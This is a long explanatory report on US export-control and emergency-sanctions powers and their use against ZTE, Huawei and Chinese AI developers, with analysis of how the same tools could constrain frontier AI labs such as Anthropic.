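# Sudden US Sanctions on Technology Firms and Emergency Power over Frontier AI Labs

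## The legal tools for acting against a technology firm overnight

The United States government can cut a technology company off from its suppliers, customers or banks within hours, usually without a court's involvement and often without warning. It has done so repeatedly since 2018. Most early targets were Chinese, including the telecommunications equipment makers ZTE and Huawei and the apps TikTok and WeChat. In 2026 the government used similar powers against an American company, Anthropic, one of the few frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). The Pentagon first excluded Anthropic from defense supply chains. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as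 the law firm Mayer Brown recounts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Most of the law behind these episodes comes from two statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover American items and some foreign-made items that depend on American technology. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions with a foreign element. BIS uses ECRA for denial orders, the Entity List and is-informed letters, while the Treasury Department imposes sanctions under IEEPA.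 The supply-chain law that the Pentagon used on Anthropic and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defense orders, work on other principles.

### Denial orders

A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports of items covered by the EAR, and bars everyone else from exporting such items to it. The federal regulation *Temporary denials* (eCFR) sets out the procedure for a faster version, the temporary denial order. BIS asks the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement to sign the order, and may do so *ex parte*, without telling the company. The Assistant Secretary must find that the public interest requires the order to prevent an "imminent violation" of export law.

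A violation counts as "imminent" if BIS shows that it is about to happen or merely that it is likely, and BIS does not need to know when. To show likelihood, it can cite past conduct that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent. An open investigation can therefore support an order before anyone has proved a violation.

The order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it any number of times, for up to a year at a time if it sees a pattern of repeated violations. The target gets a hearing only at renewal, and only if it asks for one. The hearing is ordinarily limited to oral argument, without discovery. In a May 2026 notice about one temporary order, BIS recorded that the Assistant Secretary had first issued it in August 2022 (Federal Register, 2026).

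A company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The judge has ten working days to recommend an outcome, and the Under Secretary of Commerce then has five more to accept, reject or change it. The final decision therefore rests with an official of the department that issued the order. Although three weeks is quick for litigation, it is a long time for a business that cannot ship.

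BIS can also deny export privileges as a punishment, but the target then has far better protection. Under section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department may impose such a ban as a civil penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record. After a criminal conviction for certain offenses, it may bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years. The same section also lets the department settle cases, and a settlement can include a suspended denial order, as ZTE's did.

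### The Entity List

The Entity List is a published list of parties that need a license to receive some or all items covered by the EAR. It restricts what a listed company can buy but not what it sells. Each entry states which items need a license and how BIS will treat applications, so one firm may face near-certain refusal while another gets case-by-case review.

Section 744.11 of the EAR, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, sets the test for listing. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a low bar, and a company can meet it through no fault of its own. For example, a host government that persistently blocks American inspectors can put its firms at risk of listing.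 BIS may not use section 744.11 to list a US person, a term that includes companies organized under American law. This limit is especially important for AI because most leading labs are American.

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, makes the decisions. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote.

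Any member agency can propose a name. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, the committee then votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal. There is no minimum period, so a determined government can move much faster. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. Once a decision is final, BIS publishes it as an amendment to the regulations, typically with immediate effect. The procedure does not entitle the company to notice or a hearing beforehand.

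To get off the list, a company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons. BIS may remove it if it has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume. Because the committee must agree unanimously, a single department can hold up removal. The company cannot appeal within the agency. Moloney (2025) criticizes the system as opaque and slow, and proposes that the committee give listed firms a fact-based justification, cite the provision of ECRA it relies on, and publish a realistic timetable for removals.

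### Is-informed letters

BIS publishes denial orders and Entity List entries, which name the party that the government wants to cut off, but it sends is-informed letters privately to the supplier. The letters are named for clauses in the EAR that let BIS "inform" a company that it needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately, even if the item needed no license the day before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports a lawyer's view that the letters let BIS get ahead of its own rulemaking on emerging technology. In 2022, BIS sent letters to chip companies before it published its October rule on chip exports to China.

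The finding BIS must make depends on which section it uses. Under section 744.11, BIS needs the same "specific and articulable facts" about the recipient as for an Entity List entry. Section 744.22, which the Commerce Department cited in its letter to Anthropic, concerns foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve a military-intelligence use in China, Russia or a few other countries. BIS then reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

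The letter's main advantage is speed. Under section 744.11, an official can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. The regulation assigns the task to two senior BIS officials, a Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary and a Deputy Assistant Secretary, or to someone acting at their direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the Anthropic letter himself. Neither section provides for a hearing or an expiry date. The recipient can apply for a license or try to persuade BIS to withdraw or narrow the requirement. The recipient's customers may learn of the letter only when deliveries stop.

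### Emergency orders under IEEPA

To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, under section 1701 of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and a new threat needs a new declaration. Congress set no evidentiary standard for finding that such a threat exists, but it asked the president to consult it beforehand "in every possible instance", to report immediately on any use of the powers and to report again every six months. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study, note that some observers doubt whether these oversight provisions are strong enough for such broad powers.

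Once the emergency exists, the president may investigate, regulate, cancel or forbid dealings in property, freeze them during an investigation, or "direct and compel" them. These powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Congress also exempted certain subjects, including informational materials, and that exemption became central to the TikTok litigation.

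In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court held that these verbs do not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six added that a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress, even under an emergency statute. The decision left the ordinary blocking power intact. The Court summarized the verbs as covering both sanctions on foreign actors and control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which would include an American lab with foreign customers.

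Presidents usually sign an executive order that declares the emergency and describes the kinds of people the government may sanction. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then designates particular parties. It gives no advance warning, because a warned target could move its money. Americans must immediately freeze any of the target's property they hold and stop dealing with the target. The target can petition OFAC for removal by disputing the evidence or showing that circumstances have changed, and it can also sue. A president can also forbid transactions with a named company without a designation.

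ECRA and IEEPA carry almost the same penalties. Willful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, which the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists as $374,474 under ECRA and $377,700 under IEEPA. These 2025 figures still apply because the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* canceled the annual increase. For a company that earns billions, the penalty based on transaction value and the threat of prison for its executives matter more than the fixed sum. IEEPA also protects a firm from being sued for cutting off a customer in good-faith reliance on an order.

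### Why courts rarely review export decisions

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that makes them publish proposed rules, take public comments and defend their decisions in court. Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of it. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code removes functions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review, except for civil penalties under ECRA and penalties under a companion law on foreign boycotts. The policy predates ECRA. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was alone among the major export control statutes in shielding the Commerce Department from review under the APA.

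Defenders of the exemption usually argue that export decisions depend on intelligence and diplomacy, and that a comment period would give an adversary time to stock up. But the exemption also deprives a company of the most useful argument in administrative law, that an agency acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way by ignoring evidence or failing to give reasons. OFAC has no comparable exemption, so a firm under Treasury sanctions can make that argument. Section 4821 requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but a private letter does not amend the EAR, so on a plain reading the requirement does not cover it.

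Two kinds of claim remain. The first is that BIS acted *ultra vires*, outside the powers that Congress gave it. Courts uphold these claims only when an agency has plainly broken a clear statutory limit, and ECRA contains few such limits. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, argued that the Commerce Department violated ECRA by listing it in July 2020 over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. According to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*, the statute's foreign-policy aims include protecting human rights, and it grants a residual power to take necessary action. A district court refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing during the case, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The mill was still on the list two years after it was added.

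A company can also bring constitutional claims. Courts can hear these despite a broad bar on judicial review unless Congress clearly excludes them, under *Webster v. Doe*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that Lawfare discusses in connection with Anthropic. The company might argue that the government punished it for its speech, violating the First Amendment, or deprived it of liberty or property without due process, violating the Fifth. Anthropic won on both grounds against the Pentagon in *Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), a case under a different statute. An American lab is better placed to bring such claims than most of BIS's past targets, because foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot invoke the Constitution.

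Even when a court has jurisdiction, it may defer to the executive. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, finds that judges have largely done so on trade restraints justified by national security. Evans argues that courts should keep deferring strongly on measures that stop an adversary from gaining a strategic advantage, where the government may hold secret information, but should scrutinize measures to shore up domestic industry more closely. The government would surely say that an order keeping a powerful model away from Chinese intelligence belongs in the first category. A lab's best response would be evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

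### What a frontier lab depends on

A lab needs chips to train and run its models, and it often rents them from cloud companies. Its main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. It also needs paying customers, a great deal of outside capital, and researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals. The table shows how far each legal tool applies to each of these.

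| | Denial order | Entity List (foreign firms only) | Is-informed letter | IEEPA order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exports to the named firm | Exports to the listed firm | Exports by the supplier that gets the letter | Chips in which a foreign party has an interest |
| Cloud computing | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed; asserted for AI models in June 2026 | Yes, with a foreign interest |
| Weights | The firm's transfers abroad or to foreign persons | Transfers to the listed firm | The recipient's transfers abroad or to foreign persons | Yes, with a foreign interest, subject to the information exemption |
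| Foreign staff | Their access to controlled technology | Little effect | Their access to controlled technology | Only through the foreign interest or a sanctioned person |
| Customers | Foreign customers | No direct effect | Foreign customers | Foreign customers; American ones too if the lab itself is blocked |
| Capital | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | Yes, with a foreign interest |

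The export tools depend almost entirely on whether something crosses a border. When an American company sells a chip to an American lab's data center in Texas, the sale is not an export, so BIS has no authority over it. Foreign labs are much more exposed. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that advanced chips need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the data center is, so chips sold to a Chinese lab's subsidiary in Singapore need a license too.

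Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, but not engineers on work visas. In May 2025, BIS suspended some companies' deemed export licenses along with other China-related licenses, according to a trade consultant quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025).

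BIS's authority is weakest over cloud computing. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export, so long as no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown points out that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026, would have given BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS lacked it. The letter to Anthropic rested on the assumption that BIS already had that power. If that position holds up, BIS can control any foreign customer's access to a model over the internet. Published weights are harder to control because the EAR exclude widely disseminated software. The Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that this exception covers even Anthropic's models.

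The Treasury is largely responsible for restrictions on capital. IEEPA covers property in which a foreign party has "any interest", which arguably includes property held by a frontier lab with a foreign sovereign fund among its shareholders. Read literally, the phrase could bring much of an American company's business under the statute. The president would still have to identify a threat with a substantial foreign source, and a court that had just refused to read the statute to cover tariffs might not accept that a small foreign shareholding brings the whole firm within its reach.

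### Halting a release, halting training and redirecting work

The law treats halting a lab very differently from redirecting it. Halting means stopping the lab from releasing, using or training a model, while redirecting means making it serve a purpose the government chooses, such as building a model for the military or turning its computers over to defensive security work.

A model release is the easiest thing to stop. A license requirement on foreign access blocks foreign sales, and it also blocks domestic sales if the lab cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones. Training is harder to stop because a run at an American data center, with American staff and chips the lab already has, exports nothing. BIS could slow training by barring foreign researchers from the technology, though how much would depend on how many of them the project needed. An export ban on a foreign lab stops new chips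 from arriving but does not disable those already installed. An IEEPA order could do more to an American lab by freezing payments and contracts, provided that a foreign interest was involved.

Export law mostly lets the government forbid activity, not order a lab to redirect its work. BIS can still bargain. Two weeks after its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for one of the two models. This gave it some influence over who received the model, which is far less than setting a lab's research agenda. IEEPA does include the power to "direct and compel", and a president could try to rely on it. But that power applies to dealings in property with a foreign interest, and the statute does not mention compelling engineers to work. IEEPA allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United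 States, and only against foreign persons, organizations or countries that took part, so an American lab's weights are not covered.

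## The 2018 ban on American supplies to ZTE

In the spring of 2018, a Commerce Department denial order stopped most of ZTE's business in less than four weeks. ZTE, based in Shenzhen, was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment and relied on American chips and optical parts. The department could act quickly because ZTE had agreed to the order a year earlier as part of a settlement.

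### The 2017 settlement

ZTE built networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and shipped equipment to North Korea. BIS put the company on the Entity List in March 2016 and settled with it a year later. In BIS's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2017) and the attached agreement, ZTE admitted 380 violations, including 96 in which it obstructed the investigation. Early in 2016, for example, a team of ZTE employees destroyed or hid records of the Iranian business, and each member faced a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for talking about it.

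ZTE accepted penalties of $1.19 billion from the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments. It paid $892 million, and BIS suspended the other $300 million for seven years. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it, and could activate it if ZTE broke a condition of the settlement during those years. The conditions included submitting six audits, answering BIS's questions truthfully and committing no further export violations. ZTE gave up its right to a hearing on the original charges and its right to contest the settlement in court. In return, BIS agreed to recommend removing ZTE from the Entity List.

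To impose the ban, BIS only had to find that ZTE had broken a condition of the settlement. ZTE had already accepted the Iranian case and the wording of a ban when it settled, so BIS did not have to prove the case or argue over the wording.

### False statements and the activation of the ban

The breach concerned staff discipline. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the government that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for a status report on them, including their pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. It sent them about a month after BIS's request. All but one of these employees had also received their 2016 bonuses, according to BIS's activation order in the Federal Register.

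BIS notified ZTE on March 13 that it proposed to activate the ban, and ZTE replied three days later. The company confirmed that its statements had been false, promised to recover some of the bonus money and asked BIS to wait for the results of an internal investigation. It also asked why it would knowingly risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid reprimanding staff and cutting their bonuses.

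Richard Majauskas, the acting Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, had signed the 2017 order and also decided whether ZTE had broken it. He rejected the request for more time because ZTE's motives had no bearing on whether its statements were false, and because the company had taken irrational risks throughout the original investigation. He reasoned that another $300 million in penalties was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when $892 million had not. On April 15 he activated the denial order in full, effective immediately and lasting until March 2025.

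ZTE thus had notice and a chance to answer, which a company facing a temporary denial order may not get. But the process took 33 days, and no judge took part. In a statement reproduced in Light Reading's *ZTE Hits Back at US Dept. of Commerce Over 'Denial Order'*, ZTE said it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and had given its US-appointed monitor over 132,000 pages of documents. None of BIS's new findings concerned an illegal shipment. However, the settlement had required truthful answers, and ZTE admitted it had not given them.

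The order's legal basis was a national emergency declared in 2001. The Export Administration Act of 1979, under which BIS had written its regulations, lapsed in August of that year. President George W. Bush declared the emergency under IEEPA to keep the regulations in force, and later presidents extended it every year. BIS has not needed an emergency to issue such an order since ECRA became law in August 2018, a month after the ban ended.

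### How the ban stopped production

The ban covered not only sensitive technology but also off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. It applied to every supplier and also barred them from financing ZTE's purchases of American items or servicing American items that ZTE already had.

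Fortune (2018) reported two days after the order that ZTE bought chips from Qualcomm and Intel and optical components from Acacia Communications and Lumentum. Fox Business' *Can Acacia Communications Survive the ZTE Disaster?* estimated that American companies supplied 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's hardware, but ZTE could not ship a base station or phone that lacked even one essential chip. Acacia suspended the affected sales at once. The research firm Cignal AI heard from contacts in Japan that suppliers there would also hold back until their government gave guidance. It thought ZTE had had little time to stockpile parts.

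On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its "major operating activities" had ceased. ZTE also stated in the filing, *Inside Information Announcement* (2018), that it had sufficient cash. Fortune explained a few days later that the company had run out of parts.

American suppliers felt the effects first. On April 16, the first trading day after the order, Acacia's shares fell as much as 35%, to $26, according to Bloomberg's *Optical Stocks Tumble as Customer ZTE Runs Afoul of U.S. Govt* (2018). Acacia got about a third of its revenue from ZTE. Oclaro, which got about 18% of its sales from ZTE, fell as much as 18%.

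Trading in ZTE's shares stopped on April 17 and resumed on June 13, after the company had agreed to a new settlement. The shares fell 41.6% in Hong Kong that day, to HK$14.96, according to Caixin Global's *ZTE Shares Plunge as Trading Resumes After Costly U.S. Settlement* (2018). In Shenzhen they fell by the daily limit of 10%. The two falls cut ZTE's market value by about $2.7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ZTE Shares Are Trading Again After Its Sanctions Deal With Trump* (2018). For 2018 as a whole, ZTE reported a net loss of about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion), about the size of the fine it paid that summer.

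### Trump's intervention and the new settlement

When Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced the ban, his department described it as a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions" (*Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order*, 2018). But Chinese officials raised the ban with an American trade delegation in Beijing in early May. Four days after ZTE announced that it had stopped operating, President Trump wrote in *Tweets of May 13, 2018* that he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business. He wrote "Too many jobs in China lost" and said that he had instructed the Commerce Department to "get it done".

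Fortune reported that Kevin Wolf, the Obama-era official who had started the case against ZTE, said he was "speechless". Shen (2018), in *Saving ZTE Isn't Just About Chinese Jobs*, read the reversal as a conciliatory move in the trade talks and noted that American firms also had much to lose from the ban. Acacia's shares rose 11.4% the next morning, according to *3 Tech Stocks Surging on Trump's ZTE Tweet* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2018).

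In exchange for withdrawing the ban, the Commerce Department made ZTE accept much harsher terms, set out in BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018), which both sides signed in early June. The table compares the two settlements.

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty owed to BIS | $661 million, with $300 million of it suspended | $1.761 billion: $361 million already paid, $1 billion due within 60 days and $400 million suspended in escrow |
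| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Oversight | A court-ordered monitor for three years, then an auditor whom ZTE proposed and BIS approved | A coordinator whom BIS chose, with at least six staff expected, for ten years at ZTE's expense |
| Audits | Six | Nine, including one already completed |
| Leadership | No change of board | New boards, and dismissal of everyone at or above senior vice president, within 30 days |
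| If BIS activates the ban | ZTE kept its procedural rights over alleged breaches | Notice and a chance to respond, but no administrative appeal |

The escrow account let BIS collect the suspended penalty faster. In 2017 ZTE had only promised to pay if it broke the terms, but from 2018 an American bank held the money and had to release it as soon as BIS activated the penalty.

After ZTE paid the $1 billion and deposited the $400 million in escrow, BIS lifted the ban on July 13. It had lasted 89 days. In *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, Ross said the suspended denial order, the escrow and the compliance team were three "interlocking elements" that would protect national security from then on. Including the 2017 payments, ZTE's penalties totaled about $2.29 billion.

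Many in Congress thought the deal too lenient. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chris Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer, both Democrats, added a provision to the annual defense bill to restore the penalties. ZTE's Hong Kong shares fell another 27% on June 19, after the Senate passed the bill, bringing the company's loss of market value over a week to $7.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Why ZTE Shares Are Plunging Again* (2018). House and Senate negotiators later dropped the provision. The final act barred federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE and its larger rival Huawei but did not restore the ban.

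### The suspended penalty as a lasting hold

The 2018 settlement gave BIS a presence inside ZTE through the coordinator, who reports equally to the company's management and to BIS and has full access to the staff, records and systems that bear on export compliance. If ZTE objects to something the coordinator does and the two cannot agree, BIS makes the final decision. ZTE also had to identify all Chinese government ownership of the company, and it must get approval from BIS and the Justice Department for any press release about the settlement. The obligations pass to any buyer of the business, so a merger would not end them.

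If ZTE breaks a condition before June 2028, BIS can take the escrow money, reimpose the ban for a full ten years, or do both. The threat still matters to ZTE. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company might pay the US more than $1 billion to settle allegations of foreign bribery (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025, *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*). ZTE's 2024 profit was $1.16 billion. TechNode's *ZTE may face over $1 billion US penalty* (2025) placed the alleged conduct in South America and other regions. Modern Diplomacy's *China's ZTE Could Face Over $1 Billion U.S. Penalty* (2025) judged a renewed export ban to be the more immediate danger. The 2018 conditions mainly concern export law, so bribery alone might not trigger the ban, but a false answer to BIS would.

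A suspended order is in some ways more useful to the government than an active one. The active ban hurt American suppliers, caused a diplomatic dispute and lasted less than three months. The suspended ban costs American firms nothing while ZTE complies and gives ZTE a strong reason to keep complying.

### What carries over to a frontier lab

The government stopped ZTE by giving orders to its suppliers, who faced heavy penalties if they disobeyed. It did not need to control ZTE's factories or have the company's cooperation. A foreign frontier lab that depends on American chips is open to the same kind of pressure, but the effect would be slower, because a lab can keep using the chips it already has for years, while ZTE used up components with every product it made. The ban on servicing would add to the strain, since a large computing cluster needs regular repairs.

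An American lab is much harder to stop this way. A similar order against the lab could end its foreign sales, but it would not keep the lab from buying chips in the United States.

The suspended penalty may be the more relevant precedent. Suppose BIS accused an American lab of giving foreign users access to a model without a required license. To settle the case, the lab might accept a suspended denial order and a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS could then cut off the lab's foreign business within weeks of a further breach, perhaps one as minor as an inaccurate letter about staff discipline. The lab would also have agreed to oversight that export law gives the government little power to order. ZTE replaced its board because it would otherwise have stayed closed. Even that deal covered only who ran ZTE and how it followed export law, and ZTE still chose its own products.

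ZTE was in an unusually weak position because it was a foreign company that had pleaded guilty to crimes, admitted hundreds of violations, and given up most of its means of challenging the government in court. An American lab with a clean record would have constitutional claims to bring, and BIS would have no earlier settlement to enforce against it. Officials could not create such a settlement in the middle of a crisis. The 33 days between notice and ban came after a long investigation and a year of probation. Without that history, BIS would need a temporary denial order or a different tool.

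## Huawei and Chinese AI developers on the Entity List

ZTE stopped its main operations within 24 days of losing its American suppliers. Huawei, a larger Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, went on the Entity List a year later and never stopped operating. Its revenue grew for two years, fell by more than a quarter in 2021, and had almost recovered by 2024. BIS has since listed several Chinese AI developers. Zhipu, the most useful case, has released a series of competitive models since BIS listed it in January 2025.

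### The listing of May 2019

BIS announced on May 15, 2019 that it was adding Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, effective the next day. Its main ground was a federal indictment in New York that accused Huawei of providing banned financial services to Iran and obstructing justice. Huawei pleaded not guilty, but BIS did not have to wait for a trial because the Entity List requires only reasonable cause. Suppliers now needed a license to send Huawei anything covered by the EAR, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

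Google, Intel, Qualcomm and other suppliers cut Huawei off within days of the listing. On May 20, the first Monday afterward, the main index of American chip stocks fell about 4%. The same day, BIS issued a temporary general license that allowed some dealings with Huawei for 90 days. Under the license, suppliers could keep existing networks running and send software updates to phones already on the market. They could also share information about security flaws and work with Huawei on 5G technical standards.

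The license mainly protected Huawei's customers, including small rural phone companies in the United States that had bought its equipment because it was cheap. BIS extended the license five times, until August 13, 2020. Those companies needed longer to replace the equipment, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to help them, according to a 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

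The listing also left gaps because items made abroad generally fell under the EAR only if controlled American parts or technology made up more than 25% of their value. The American memory-chip maker Micron stopped shipping to Huawei, then resumed some sales in June 2019 after studying the rules and concluding that the EAR did not cover those products. Later that month, President Trump met President Xi in Japan and said American companies could sell to Huawei again where national security allowed. The Commerce Department then began granting some licenses.

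### The 2020 rules on foreign-made chips

Huawei designed its own phone and server chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the best of them. These chips contained too little American content to need a license. But TSMC, like every other advanced chipmaker, used American manufacturing equipment, and HiSilicon used American design software.

In May 2020, BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign goods made with American technology. Under the new version, a chip needed a license if Huawei had designed it and the factory had used certain American equipment or software. BIS gave manufacturers 120 days to ship chips that were already in production. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended shipments in mid-September, even though Huawei had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019.

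Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. On August 17, 2020, BIS removed that option by extending the rule to any chip made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip was going into a Huawei product. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

The two rules did far more damage than the original listing. They worked because no other country could replace the American equipment in advanced chip factories, and a foreign manufacturer that disobeyed risked losing access to that equipment.

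### Huawei's losses and recovery

The table shows figures from Huawei's annual reports, in billions of yuan. The consumer business consists mostly of phones, tablets and laptops.

| Year | Total revenue | Consumer business |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 348.9 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 251.5 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 |

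The loss of Google hurt Huawei mainly outside China. Starting with the Mate 30 in September 2019, new Huawei phones could no longer come with Google's app store, maps or YouTube. Those services were already unavailable in China, so buyers there hardly noticed, and many switched to Huawei. China's share of Huawei's revenue rose from about half in 2018 to about two-thirds in 2020. In the second quarter of 2020, Huawei briefly shipped more phones than any other company in the world.

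Huawei could not offset the loss of TSMC in this way. Its stockpile of chips ran down, and in November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy parts freely. Huawei's consumer revenue halved in 2021, partly because of the sale, though Huawei sold the brand because of the restrictions.

Licenses to sell to Huawei reduced the effect of the US sanctions. From November 2020 to April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licenses, worth $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents that House Republicans published. Qualcomm, for example, could sell Huawei chips for 4G phones but not for 5G ones. The department revoked some of the remaining licenses in May 2024.

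Huawei meanwhile put more than a fifth of its revenue into research. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and an advanced chip made in China by SMIC. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had used a 7-nanometer process. Three years earlier, TSMC had been making Huawei's chips on a better, 5-nanometer process. The restrictions had set back Huawei's high-end phone business by three years and left it with a less advanced process than it had used in 2020, but they had also given SMIC a large customer with a strong reason to help it improve. Huawei's revenue in 2024 was 3% below its 2020 peak. It had also become China's leading supplier of AI chips, so AI developers that later lost American supplies had a domestic alternative.

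### SenseTime and the other 2019 listings

In October 2019, BIS listed 28 Chinese organizations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies and eight were companies, including the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. BIS said they had been involved in mass detention and high-technology surveillance.

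SenseTime's revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to 3.4 billion in 2023, mostly because Chinese cities were buying fewer surveillance systems. In its listing prospectus, the company said the restrictions had done limited harm partly because BIS had named only a subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, and they did not apply to the rest of the group. SenseTime launched a family of large language models in April 2023 and said it had 27,000 graphics processors running.

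The Treasury disrupted SenseTime's finances more directly in December 2021, when it barred Americans from investing in the company a week before its shares were due to start trading in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the share sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

iFlytek is the clearest early example of a developer moving to Chinese hardware. In October 2023 it opened a computing cluster built with Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and it has since trained its Spark language models on Chinese chips. Its revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, to 23 billion yuan. Most of that came from products such as classroom software, so the figure shows that the company survived rather than that its models kept pace with the best.

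### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and develops the GLM family of language models. BIS added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

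Zhipu has kept releasing models quickly since then. In July 2025 it published GLM-4.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 355 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In February 2026 it published GLM-5, which is about twice as large. By September 2026, an American frontier lab was reporting that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own and was at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, and added that anyone could strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

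The listing did not restrict that release, because Zhipu was giving the model away rather than buying something. It also does not forbid Americans to use the model.

Zhipu could also still raise money. It sold shares in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, at HK$116.20 each, and raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million). The shares rose 13% on the first day. In 2024, the company had lost almost 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million yuan. The House report says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help China's leading developers sustain heavy losses, which makes a company on the Entity List less dependent on foreign investors.

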